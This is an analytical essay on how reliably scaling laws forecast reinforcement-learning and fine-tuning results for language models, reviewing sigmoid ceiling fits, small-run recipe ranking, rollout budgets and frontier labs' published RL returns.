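Suppose two RL runs follow the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues exactly, both starting from a pass rate of 0.2. The first has a ceiling of 0.6, with C_mid = 4 and B = 1. The second has a ceiling of 0.8, with C_mid = 9.04 and B = 0.85.

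| Compute | Ceiling 0.6 | Ceiling 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.520 | 0.571 | 0.051 |
| 64 | 0.576 | 0.704 | 0.128 |

From 1 to 4 units of compute, the two runs' pass rates never differ by more than about 0.003. In the ScaleRL experiments, each point came from 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. At pass rates like these, random variation in the answers alone could give a point a typical error of up to 0.004. If a developer measured the first run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and described the results with the second run's curve, the R² would be 0.998, but the ceiling would be wrong by 0.2.

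Such data are compatible even with a ceiling of 1.0. A sigmoid with that ceiling, C_mid = 16 and B = 0.79 stays within 0.005 of the first curve from 1 to 4 units and reaches 0.80 at 64 units.

This is because a short stretch of data mainly determines the height and slope of the curve, while the sigmoid has three constants to estimate. If q is the share of the total gain achieved so far, the slope against the natural logarithm of compute is (A − R₀) · B · q(1 − q). At 4 units, the run with the lowest ceiling has achieved half of its gain, the next a third and the last a quarter. All three are at 0.40, and their slopes are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, so a small gain that is half complete looks almost the same as a larger gain that is a quarter complete.

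Only the bend in the curve distinguishes the ceilings, so the data must extend to where the curve flattens. In the example, the first run has made nine-tenths of its gain by 36 units, when the second is ahead by 0.10. The main ScaleRL forecasts began at about that stage, which makes their ceilings more trustworthy. The study's margin of ±0.02 comes from repeating a run, so it includes chance differences between runs but not the error from stopping too early.

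### Ceilings in practice

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had this problem with its chess models. Of the four sizes that went through RL, only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough to level off. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted ceilings only for those ten runs, and estimated that the larger models would need about ten times as much RL compute per run to level off.

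The ten ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a linear function of pretraining loss accounted for 90 percent of the variation. This suggests that a better-pretrained model has a higher ceiling as well as a higher score at a given amount of RL. But the ten models were all the same size, so the result can't show whether loss or the number of pretraining tokens is the better predictor. The team's joint law uses a log-linear formula, which they derived as an approximation to the early part of a sigmoid. They warn that the formula's lack of a ceiling is not evidence that RL can improve a model without limit.

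The fits in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* show that fitted ceilings can vary widely when the data doesn't determine them. After 200 steps, the run on math problems scored 87.4 percent on MATH-500, and the run with added coding problems scored 88.3 percent. The fitted ceiling was 100 percent for the math run, the highest value the fit allowed, and 90.4 percent for the run with coding problems. Cheng and colleagues say these values describe the shapes of the fitted curves and don't establish long-run limits.

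Another example is the LiveCodeBench ceiling that fell by more than 10 points when the team switched from GPU-hours to training steps. A run's true ceiling can't depend on the unit. The fitted ceiling wouldn't either if log GPU-hours were an exactly linear function of log steps, because changing the unit would then change only C_mid and B. Cheng and colleagues report that the relationship was close to linear, so a small departure from linearity was enough to move this ceiling. The others moved by about 3 points or less.

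### Refitting on part of the data

Researchers often test a fit by leaving out some of the data and fitting again. The fitted ceiling of the theorem-proving system in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* changed little in such tests. It had a standard deviation of 1.1 percent across 100 refits, each on a random half of the points, and removing the last 30 percent of the data lowered it by 1.6 percent.

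The random halves show that the estimated ceiling doesn't depend on a few odd measurements, but not that the sigmoid is the right formula, because each half still covers nearly the whole run and the team fitted the same formula every time. If the real curve departs from a sigmoid after the last measurement, all 100 fits can give the same wrong ceiling.

The fits also don't show how much a second run would differ. The team fitted the share of problems solved at least once so far. Each point includes all the earlier successes, so the share can never fall, and neighboring points are much more alike than separate measurements would be.

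Removing the end of the data is a better test, because the formula then has to predict results it wasn't fitted to. But cutting the last 30 percent shortens the range by only about half a doubling of compute. The strongest reason to trust this ceiling is that the fit covers a long range, from 100,000 attempted proofs to several million. That constrains the curve far better than the fourfold range in the example above.

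The tests matter because the team compares methods by their ceilings. In the full system, one copy of the model writes practice theorems for the solver, and another, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated they are. Its fitted ceiling was 67.1 percent, compared with 65.5 percent without the Guide. That gap of 1.6 points is only slightly more than the 1.1 percent below which the team advises caution. Better evidence for the Guide is that the full system had solved more problems at every point in training.

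At around 4 million attempts, the version without the Guide began producing far more theorems that the solver could prove, but they had become long and convoluted, and proving them didn't help with the target problems. Refitting to resampled earlier points would not have revealed that change.

### Why both formulas fit

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the sigmoid and the log-linear law are so hard to tell apart. They analyze a simplified model that answers a problem in two stages, first picking a strategy from a fixed list and then writing an answer with it. Their theorems about scaling rest on several further assumptions:

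- Training uses a single problem and changes the model continuously instead of in steps, with a KL penalty close to zero.
- After a certain point, the model has finished learning how to carry out the strategies, and only its choice among them still changes.
- At that point, all the strategies that work are equally likely, and so are all those that don't.
- The training carries over to the test problems and helps there, but only by changing which strategies the model picks.

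A single number then describes the progress of training: u, the probability of picking a strategy that works. It grows according to

du/dC = k · [u(1 − u)]²

Here C is the training time since that point, used as a stand-in for compute, and k is a constant. The factor u(1 − u) appears twice, once because RL has little effect on the odds of picking a working strategy when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, and once because a given change in the odds moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

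The solution is S-shaped, but it is neither a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute nor a straight line. According to the theorems, both formulas approximate it over a limited range. If u rises from a to b, each can match the average test score with an error that shrinks in proportion to (b − a)², so halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter.

A straight line and a sigmoid can fit the same data almost equally well. Suppose u starts at 0.1, and we fit a line and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1 to the stretch where u rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The best fit of each misses the true curve by at most about 0.003. After compute doubles again, u is 0.92. The sigmoid predicts 0.93, while the line predicts 1.15, which is impossible for a probability. But the sigmoid did well partly because we gave it the correct ceiling, which nobody knows in a real run.

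The theorems give less support to either formula than they might seem to, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range, with an error that shrinks in the same way. The theory does add a plausible mechanism and explicit limits on the error. The main text gives limits below 1 percent for ranges of up to 30 points, but in an appendix the limit for a range from 0.65 to 0.95 is about 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear law. The sigmoid has the tighter limit for most of the other ranges that Cheng and colleagues plotted.

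Even in this idealized setting, the A in the fitted sigmoid may differ from the score training eventually reaches. The theory predicts that both formulas will fit part of a run well, so a good fit there can't be evidence for one over the other. Only later measurements can distinguish them, and when Cheng and colleagues extended their runs from step 200 to step 350, the better formula depended on the data mixture.

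### Smooth averages of uneven tasks

A curve can also fit well because it describes an average. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how the scores of five models working as agents rise over 12 hours on 134 tasks. A sigmoid in the logarithm of time fits the average scores with an R² of at least 0.993, and fits to the first 6.5 hours accurately predicted scores for the remaining hours. But the fit gets worse when fewer tasks are averaged, and the paper describes this scaling law as sharp only across many diverse tasks.

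An average score can follow a sigmoid even if no individual task does. Suppose each task goes from unsolved to solved all at once, and the logarithms of the times when this happens follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one. The average score is then exactly a sigmoid in the logarithm of time. Its midpoint is the time by which half of the tasks are solved, and its steepness depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty.

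In that case, the fitted constants would depend on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks as much as on the model. The law could still be useful for forecasting the average over the same tasks, but not for predicting when the model will learn to do a particular one.

### How well published fits hold up

*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers by Li and colleagues, found that many leave out details needed to check a scaling law. Most of the papers were about pretraining, and 45 fitted a formula. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 released their scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each fit used fewer than 50.

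These details can change the conclusion. According to the survey, one attempt to reproduce a fit by Hoffmann and colleagues failed to recover their formula. Another group reproduced the conflicting advice of both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams by changing the learning-rate schedule, a few other training settings and which parameters it counted.

RL researchers face similar choices, even when they fit the same sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues usually dropped the first 1,500 GPU-hours and searched for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. Cheng and colleagues used every measurement after the start of training and allowed any ceiling from 0 to 1. The self-play team dropped all measurements before 100,000 attempts and counted compute from that point. Each choice is defensible, but ceilings from different studies aren't directly comparable.

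Predicting test scores is harder than predicting loss, even without post-training. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the 46 tasks from an earlier study of pretrained models by how scores changed as pretraining loss improved. On 18 tasks (39 percent), the relationship was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, were noisy or improved suddenly.

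The 39 percent excludes tasks that improved suddenly, which Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular because S-shaped curves are difficult to extrapolate. Most RL studies that fit a sigmoid would count an S-shape as a success. The figure also comes from one set of models. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study, three showed clearly different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. Scores on BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

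The choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models pretrained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a reading test, than models pretrained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, although the models and their test scores were the same.

A later study from Apple is more favorable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted test scores directly from pretraining compute, without using loss. With 20 training tokens per parameter, their formula is

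−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests for random guessing. They fitted it separately to each of 12 benchmarks and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and it ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and they excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance, where results are noisiest. Lourie and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks and the effects of changing the data or the setup. The results suggest that test scores can be predictable when the training recipe is fixed and the small models already show some ability on the task.

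Successful extrapolation may not show which formula is correct. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, with six constants instead of two. Its average error was 2.5 points, and each formula had the smaller error on six of the 12 benchmarks. Their simple formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100 percent with unlimited compute. They acknowledge that mislabeled questions can make 100 percent unreachable, and offer a version with a lower ceiling. The exact ceiling may matter little over a factor of 6.7 in compute, but it could matter a great deal over a factor of a thousand.

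### Why small runs are not enough

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use two terms from the social sciences to describe the gap between fitting and forecasting. Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate is reliable, given a limited and noisy sample. External validity concerns whether the finding carries over to the case of interest, such as a much larger training run. More small runs, repeated seeds and resampling can all improve statistical validity, but they can't establish external validity. König and colleagues point out that calling something a scaling law is usually a claim about external validity. Testing that claim requires training at a larger scale and comparing the result with the forecast.

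One developer accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. But several studies found that scaling laws for model size and data held only while the composition of the pretraining data stayed the same. And if an ability appears only above a certain size, smaller models can't show how it will develop.

A forecast can only be confirmed by doing the run it was meant to inform, so developers rely on the formula's record. If it has correctly predicted several larger runs, they have some reason to trust it for the next similar one. Pretraining laws have such a record over factors of a thousand or more in compute. The published forecasts for RL on language models mostly extend by a factor of two or three, so they support planning a run twice as long much better than one a hundred times as long.

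### Pretraining laws depend on data too

Some of the evidence against post-training laws is that results change with the base model's training data. That objection would count against pretraining laws as well. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They fitted the formula

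L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on ordinary text and L_y is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of L_x and L_y that models trained on a given corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The formula fit nearly all the models well, but changing the pretraining corpus moved them onto a different curve. Switching between Llama and Mamba, which have very different architectures, changed the curve only slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect too, and model size and optimizer settings made almost no difference.

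Three of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the contrast:

| Architecture | Pretraining corpus | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama | C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 |

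The two Llama models have the same average loss on ordinary text, but their losses on test answers differ by 0.74. The Llama and Mamba models trained on C4 are almost equal on both measures. Fitting the relationship on one corpus and applying it to models trained on the other would produce large errors, even though the same formula fits both.

Dependence on data therefore doesn't rule out a law, though its constants apply only to a particular corpus. The comparison is limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy and did no post-training. Loss is also easier to predict than accuracy. They found a smooth loss curve even on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which one of the models never scored better than chance.

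In the closest published equivalent for RL, Tan and colleagues switched from Qwen to Llama and also found that the constants changed but the formula did not. But the two model families differ in much more than their data.

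## Choosing recipes with small runs, and what frontier developers report

When developers choose between two training sets, or divide a fixed budget between more answers and more updates, they often need to know only which option will do better at full scale, not what it will score. Small runs may be enough to rank the options correctly even when the ceilings fitted to them are unreliable, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order.

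### Seven training sets at two model sizes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this for SFT data. They took a pool of 90,000 instruction examples and searched for the best way to cut it down, using sequences of steps such as removing near-duplicates, keeping the examples most relevant to the tests, or sampling at random. To score a sequence, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the examples that remained and averaged its results on four tests of science, math, reasoning and general knowledge. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on seven of the resulting training sets:

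| Training set | Score at 1.5B | Rank at 1.5B | Score at 7B | Rank at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| B | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| C | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| D | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| E | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| F | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| G | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of sets and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here n is 7 and S is 10, which gives 0.82. Of the 21 pairs of sets, 17 kept their order.

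B, the winner at 1.5 billion parameters, finished only 0.02 points behind A at 7 billion. The larger ranking errors were further down. At 1.5 billion parameters, E beat C by 2.8 points and D by 4.3, but at 7 billion it lost to them by 2.5 and 1.1. A developer who took the top three sets from the small model forward to a larger test would have kept E, which came fifth at 7 billion, and dropped C, which nearly tied for first. F and G were almost level at 1.5 billion parameters but 5 points apart at 7 billion, so the small model's scores didn't show which would do worse.

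When Wu and colleagues repeated one sequence on the small model with three random seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points, so E's lead over C and D at that size was probably real. The large model's scores are harder to judge without repeats. C's near-tie for first place depends on GPQA, a four-choice science test on which none of the seven models beat the 25 percent expected from guessing. Leaving GPQA out of the average doesn't change the order at 7 billion parameters, but it puts C 2 points behind A.

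The correlation of 0.82 also depends heavily on F and G, which were bad at both sizes. Among the other five sets it is only 0.6, and a random ordering of five sets would give a correlation at least that high about one time in six. The small model was good at identifying the bad training sets but much less reliable at ordering the decent ones.

The paper's main results allow a second comparison, between models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Eight of the methods, including training on the whole pool, used the same selection rule at both sizes, and the rank correlation between their results at the two sizes is 0.79. A filter that favors varied instructions was the best of the eight on the smaller model, where it beat the whole pool by 1.7 points, but its lead fell to 0.1 points on the larger model.

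These reversals matter for developers who use small models to refine a recipe. In one test, reordering the filtering steps, or removing or replacing one, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter score by 0.5 to 0.9 points. E's lead over C was at least three times as large, and it still didn't hold on a larger model. Wu and colleagues treat the small model's ranking as an approximate signal and recommend testing on the larger model before drawing final conclusions.

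### The learning rate can decide the winner

The ranking of datasets can change with the training settings, even at the same model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies pretraining data, but its argument applies whenever datasets are compared by training models on them. Data teams usually train a small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. The team that trains the full-size model then tunes the settings for the chosen dataset. The comparison can therefore pick a dataset that did well only because the shared settings happened to suit it.

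In one example, the Princeton-led group trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a more strictly deduplicated version. The original gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the ranking.

They explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. The step changes the validation loss by approximately

−aη + bη²

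where η is the learning rate. The constant a measures how closely the direction in which the dataset pushes the model matches the direction that lowers validation loss, and b measures the effect of the loss surface's curvature. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 2, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by 0.0425. At 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.12 and the second by 0.14, so the order reverses.

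Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a tiny learning rate, where the second term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 pretraining datasets, comparing the small model's ranking with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. At a common learning rate of 0.0003, the two rankings disagreed badly. At a tiny one (the paper gives both 0.00001 and 0.000001), the rank correlation was above 0.95. The small models didn't need tuning for each dataset, which would have taken much more compute. They also prove, for a simplified type of network, that training at a small enough learning rate ranks datasets by their best achievable loss as the network gets wider.

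This agreement is much better than the SFT study found, and it holds over an eightfold increase in size instead of a fivefold one. But the comparison concerns pretraining and uses validation loss, which is less noisy than an average of four test scores. The remedy may not work for RL, because a tiny learning rate could hide differences in stability, which were large between some recipes in the ScaleRL experiments. It also wouldn't help when curves cross late in training, as they did for ScaleRL's two batch sizes.

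### Dividing an RL budget

Small runs can also be used to predict a good setting instead of a winning recipe. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours studying how to divide a fixed RL budget. They measure compute by the number of answers the model writes during training:

C = P × n × M

P is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of answers (often called rollouts) per problem, and M is the number of updates. A developer limited to a million answers in total, with 32 problems per update, can run about 3,900 updates with 8 answers per problem, but only 61 with 512.

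The team mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of math problems. The model initially solved the easy ones in 30 to 60 percent of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6 percent. For each n, they fitted a sigmoid to the validation score as compute grew, then found which n had the highest curve at each compute budget.

The best number of answers per problem, n, rises with the budget, C, and then levels off. With few answers per problem, the model improves quickly but soon stops, while with many it improves slowly at first but for longer. On the easy problems, 512 answers per problem was best at the largest budgets, and larger values, up to 2,048, did no better. A sigmoid relating the log of the best n to log C fit this pattern well.

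Sampling more answers per problem gives a less noisy estimate of how to update the model. However, a developer could spend the same compute on more updates, which would be the better choice in an idealized setting with a single problem. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between that setting and training on many problems to interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. At equal compute, training with 128 answers per problem spread the improvement more evenly and left fewer problems unsolved than training with 8.

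The best n also depends on what the developer wants to improve. On easy problems, getting the model to answer correctly on all four attempts took a larger n than getting it to answer correctly at least once. On hard problems, getting at least one correct answer took the larger n, because the model needed many attempts to find a rare correct answer.

The number of problems per update, P, mattered less than n. On the easy set, varying n changed the validation score by up to 9.2 percent, while varying P changed it by up to 1.9 percent. On the hard set, the figures were closer, at 3.1 and 2.2 percent. The team therefore recommends choosing n from the fitted curve, setting P to the smallest value that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

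They then checked whether the rule survives a change of conditions:

| Change | Effect on the best number of answers per problem |
|---|---|
| Hard problems instead of easy ones | Still rises with compute, but levels off sooner; 512 does worse |
| 500 training problems instead of 6,000 | Levels off at 256; with 512, the model overfits |
| Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B | More than 8 is still better at high compute, but on easy problems the score levels off or falls at 128 |
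| Mixtures of easy and hard problems | Larger values still win at high compute, but from a different budget |
| PPO or CISPO instead of GRPO | Same general trend |

The direction of the rule held up well, but the fitted numbers did not transfer between models. A developer who fitted the curve on Qwen2.5-7B and used 512 answers per problem for Llama would have gone well past the useful range. The rule also became irregular on hard problems when the total number of answers per update was fixed, and the best n sometimes fell as the number of updates grew.

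This helps explain why the number of answers per problem seemed unimportant in the ScaleRL study, which tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total per update fixed. Cheng and colleagues covered a much wider range and let the total vary.

The rule has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Its main curves are fitted to all the measured budgets, so they don't test whether the smaller budgets alone would have predicted where n levels off. That level is as hard to predict as the ceiling of a training run. The curves also use only the points at which a run set a new record. This is sensible for someone who will keep the best checkpoint, but it discards any later decline, so a run that collapses can look like one that levels off. The method also required first finding a stable recipe, which differed between the easy and hard problem sets. A KL penalty and a bonus for varied output worked best on easy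 problems but made training unstable on hard ones.

### Better evidence from games

Zheng and colleagues tested hyperparameter laws more strictly, using the space shooter Starpilot and the survival and dungeon game Craftax. At each of seven compute budgets, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four model sizes. They fitted power laws to the best settings at the smaller budgets, then used them to predict the best settings at ten times the largest budget in the fit.

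The predicted settings did almost as well as the best ones in the full search. They earned an average reward per game of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8. According to the final fits, when compute increases tenfold, the best batch size grows about 2.5 times in Starpilot and 1.8 times in Craftax, while the best learning rate hardly changes. For Craftax, the paper's text and table are inconsistent on whether the learning rate rises or falls slightly.

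A second set of laws predicted the best model size, again at ten times the compute. In Starpilot, the prediction was 31 percent too high, yet the resulting agent was only 8 Elo points weaker than the best one. In Craftax, the prediction was within 3 percent of the best size, and the agent was 25 points weaker. Performance changes little near the best setting, so a predicted setting can be noticeably wrong and still be a good choice.

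A law that predicts the score itself lacks this advantage. At 100 times the compute, the performance law overestimated the agents by about 80 Elo points in both games, or about 11 percentage points in win rate. The Craftax agent still reached 54.0 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6 percent for the previous best. The settings therefore worked well in practice, but we can't tell whether they were the best ones, because nobody ran the alternatives at that scale.

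In Craftax, the larger of two models performed better at 10^14 operations, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times, so a developer who compared them only at the middle budget would have chosen the wrong one for a longer run. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward. Switching from one skill to another requires less capacity than adding a skill, so the smaller model did better for a while because it could practice more with the same compute. Language models trained on several subjects at once might go through similar phases, though this experiment can't show that they do.

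### Meta's account of Muse Spark

Companies with the largest training runs have published much less detail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), one of the more explicit accounts, reports that RL brought "smooth, predictable gains" to Muse Spark, a reasoning model released in April 2026. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both grew log-linearly with the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on held-out tasks.

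If the curves are representative, they show that a frontier company kept a large RL run stable, which many of the recipes in the ScaleRL study failed to do at much smaller scale. They are weaker evidence for a scaling law. In describing the curves, Meta gives no axis values or fitted constants and mentions no failed runs. It also doesn't say whether anyone predicted the curves beforehand or fitted them to the results afterward. OpenAI, by contrast, used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the run began.

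Meta's pretraining claim is closer to that standard. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models, compared the compute needed to reach a given performance, and concluded that its new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta also calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", and Fortune (2026) reports that each generation is meant to validate the last before Meta trains larger models. This would test whether Meta's RL results carry over between model sizes, if it publishes the forecasts along with the outcomes.

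Measuring compute in training steps is also a problem, because each step takes more compute when answers are longer. Answer length can change during training. Meta reports that on some tests Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to use far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again. A trend that is a straight line against the logarithm of steps therefore may not be straight against the logarithm of compute.

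Meta interprets the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less varied. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the pass@16 results come from problems the model trained on, and the held-out curve covers only accuracy. Pass@16 can also rise because the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If its success rate on a problem goes from 1 to 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts goes from 15 to 56 percent.

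### Estimating the returns from OpenAI's charts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to work out the returns to RL from charts that OpenAI had released. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compares two ways to spend compute on a reasoning model: more RL during training, or more inference, which means letting the finished model write more tokens per question. The launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, included a chart of each, with scores on AIME problems against the logarithm of compute. A later chart extended the RL curve to its successor, o3. The values that Ord takes from the charts imply the following:

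| Compute increased | Score on AIME | Gain per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for o1, 100 times | 20% → 80% | 30 points | 100 times |
| RL for o1, 100 times | 33% → 66% | 16.5 points | about 4,300 times |
| RL for o1 and o3, 10,000 times | 26% → 88% | 15.5 points | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching 100 times more inference therefore takes about 10,000 times more RL. By the same rule, ten times more RL should be worth about three times more inference. This fits a chart in which o3, with about ten times o1's RL, matched o1 with a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests. This is weaker support because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 had, and infers that ten times o3's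 amount would fit the pattern.

Developers could at first scale up RL despite its poor returns because it used so little of the total training compute. If RL goes from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute, the total rises by only about 9 percent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before it became too expensive, and he expected later gains to come mostly from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model.

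Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow by a factor of a million to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. This estimate is much more speculative, because it combines the ratio above with an outside estimate that 100 times more pretraining compute is equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, and assumes that both hold far beyond the range of the charts.

### Objections to the 10,000-fold estimate

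Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts contain few points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. The second objection is only partly fair, since Ord found a version of the o1 chart that marks relative amounts of compute. The absolute amounts and the details of the training are still unknown.

The slope also depends on the recipe, which is a bigger problem. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL took little compute, so later models probably got more from the same amount.

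The two data mixtures in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* show how much this could matter. Their fitted gains on AIME 2024 were about 13 and 22 points per tenfold increase in compute. At those rates, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 41,000 times as much compute with the first mixture and about 530 times as much with the second. Neither number is a forecast, because the runs used a small model and covered far less than that range. But a modest change to the data mixture changed the estimate by a factor of nearly 80, and Ord's 10,000 lies between the two results.

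Readers of the online version of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale?*, raised two other objections. One was that RL also raises the level of performance at which more inference stops helping. If so, no amount of inference would let an early model match a later one on the hardest tasks, and an exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute applies only to tasks that both models can eventually solve. Ord agreed that RL lets models make use of longer reasoning, but replied that developers must pay for that reasoning to get most of the benefit.

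Ord had explained the shallow slope by pointing out that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does. The other objection, from a reader, was that a constant disadvantage moves a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as it went on.

Ord accepted this and suggested how it might happen. In DeepSeek's R1, answers grew at a roughly constant rate, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half as steep. The reader pointed out that developers could avoid some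 of this loss by controlling answer length.

This calculation also matters for Meta's chart. If Muse Spark's answers had grown steadily longer throughout training, a plot against steps would have made the returns on compute look twice as good as they were. But on some tests the answers got longer, then shorter, then longer again, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

The same reader suspected that overfitting was also lowering the returns, because developers had increased RL compute much faster than they had collected new problems. This is consistent with *IsoCompute Playbook*, where the model overfitted on 500 problems at a setting that worked well with 6,000. If overfitting is part of the cause, the slope should improve as developers spend more on data.

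Epoch AI also disputes the economic conclusion. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach about the same score that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Falling costs wouldn't make RL scale better, but they would make the longer reasoning that RL encourages cheaper to use.

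### Gains that don't come from more compute

Frontier developers also keep changing their recipes, so a slope measured on one model may not apply to the next. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Two years at that rate would cut the requirement 36-fold. The estimate covers training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much RL has improved. Still, it suggests that reliably picking better recipes in small runs may help a developer more than forecasting exactly what the current recipe would do with ten times the compute.

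Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 pretraining laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released OpenAI's trend going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model is after pretraining, but the loss doesn't depend on the RL that follows. Two models could therefore be at the same point on these curves after very different amounts of RL.
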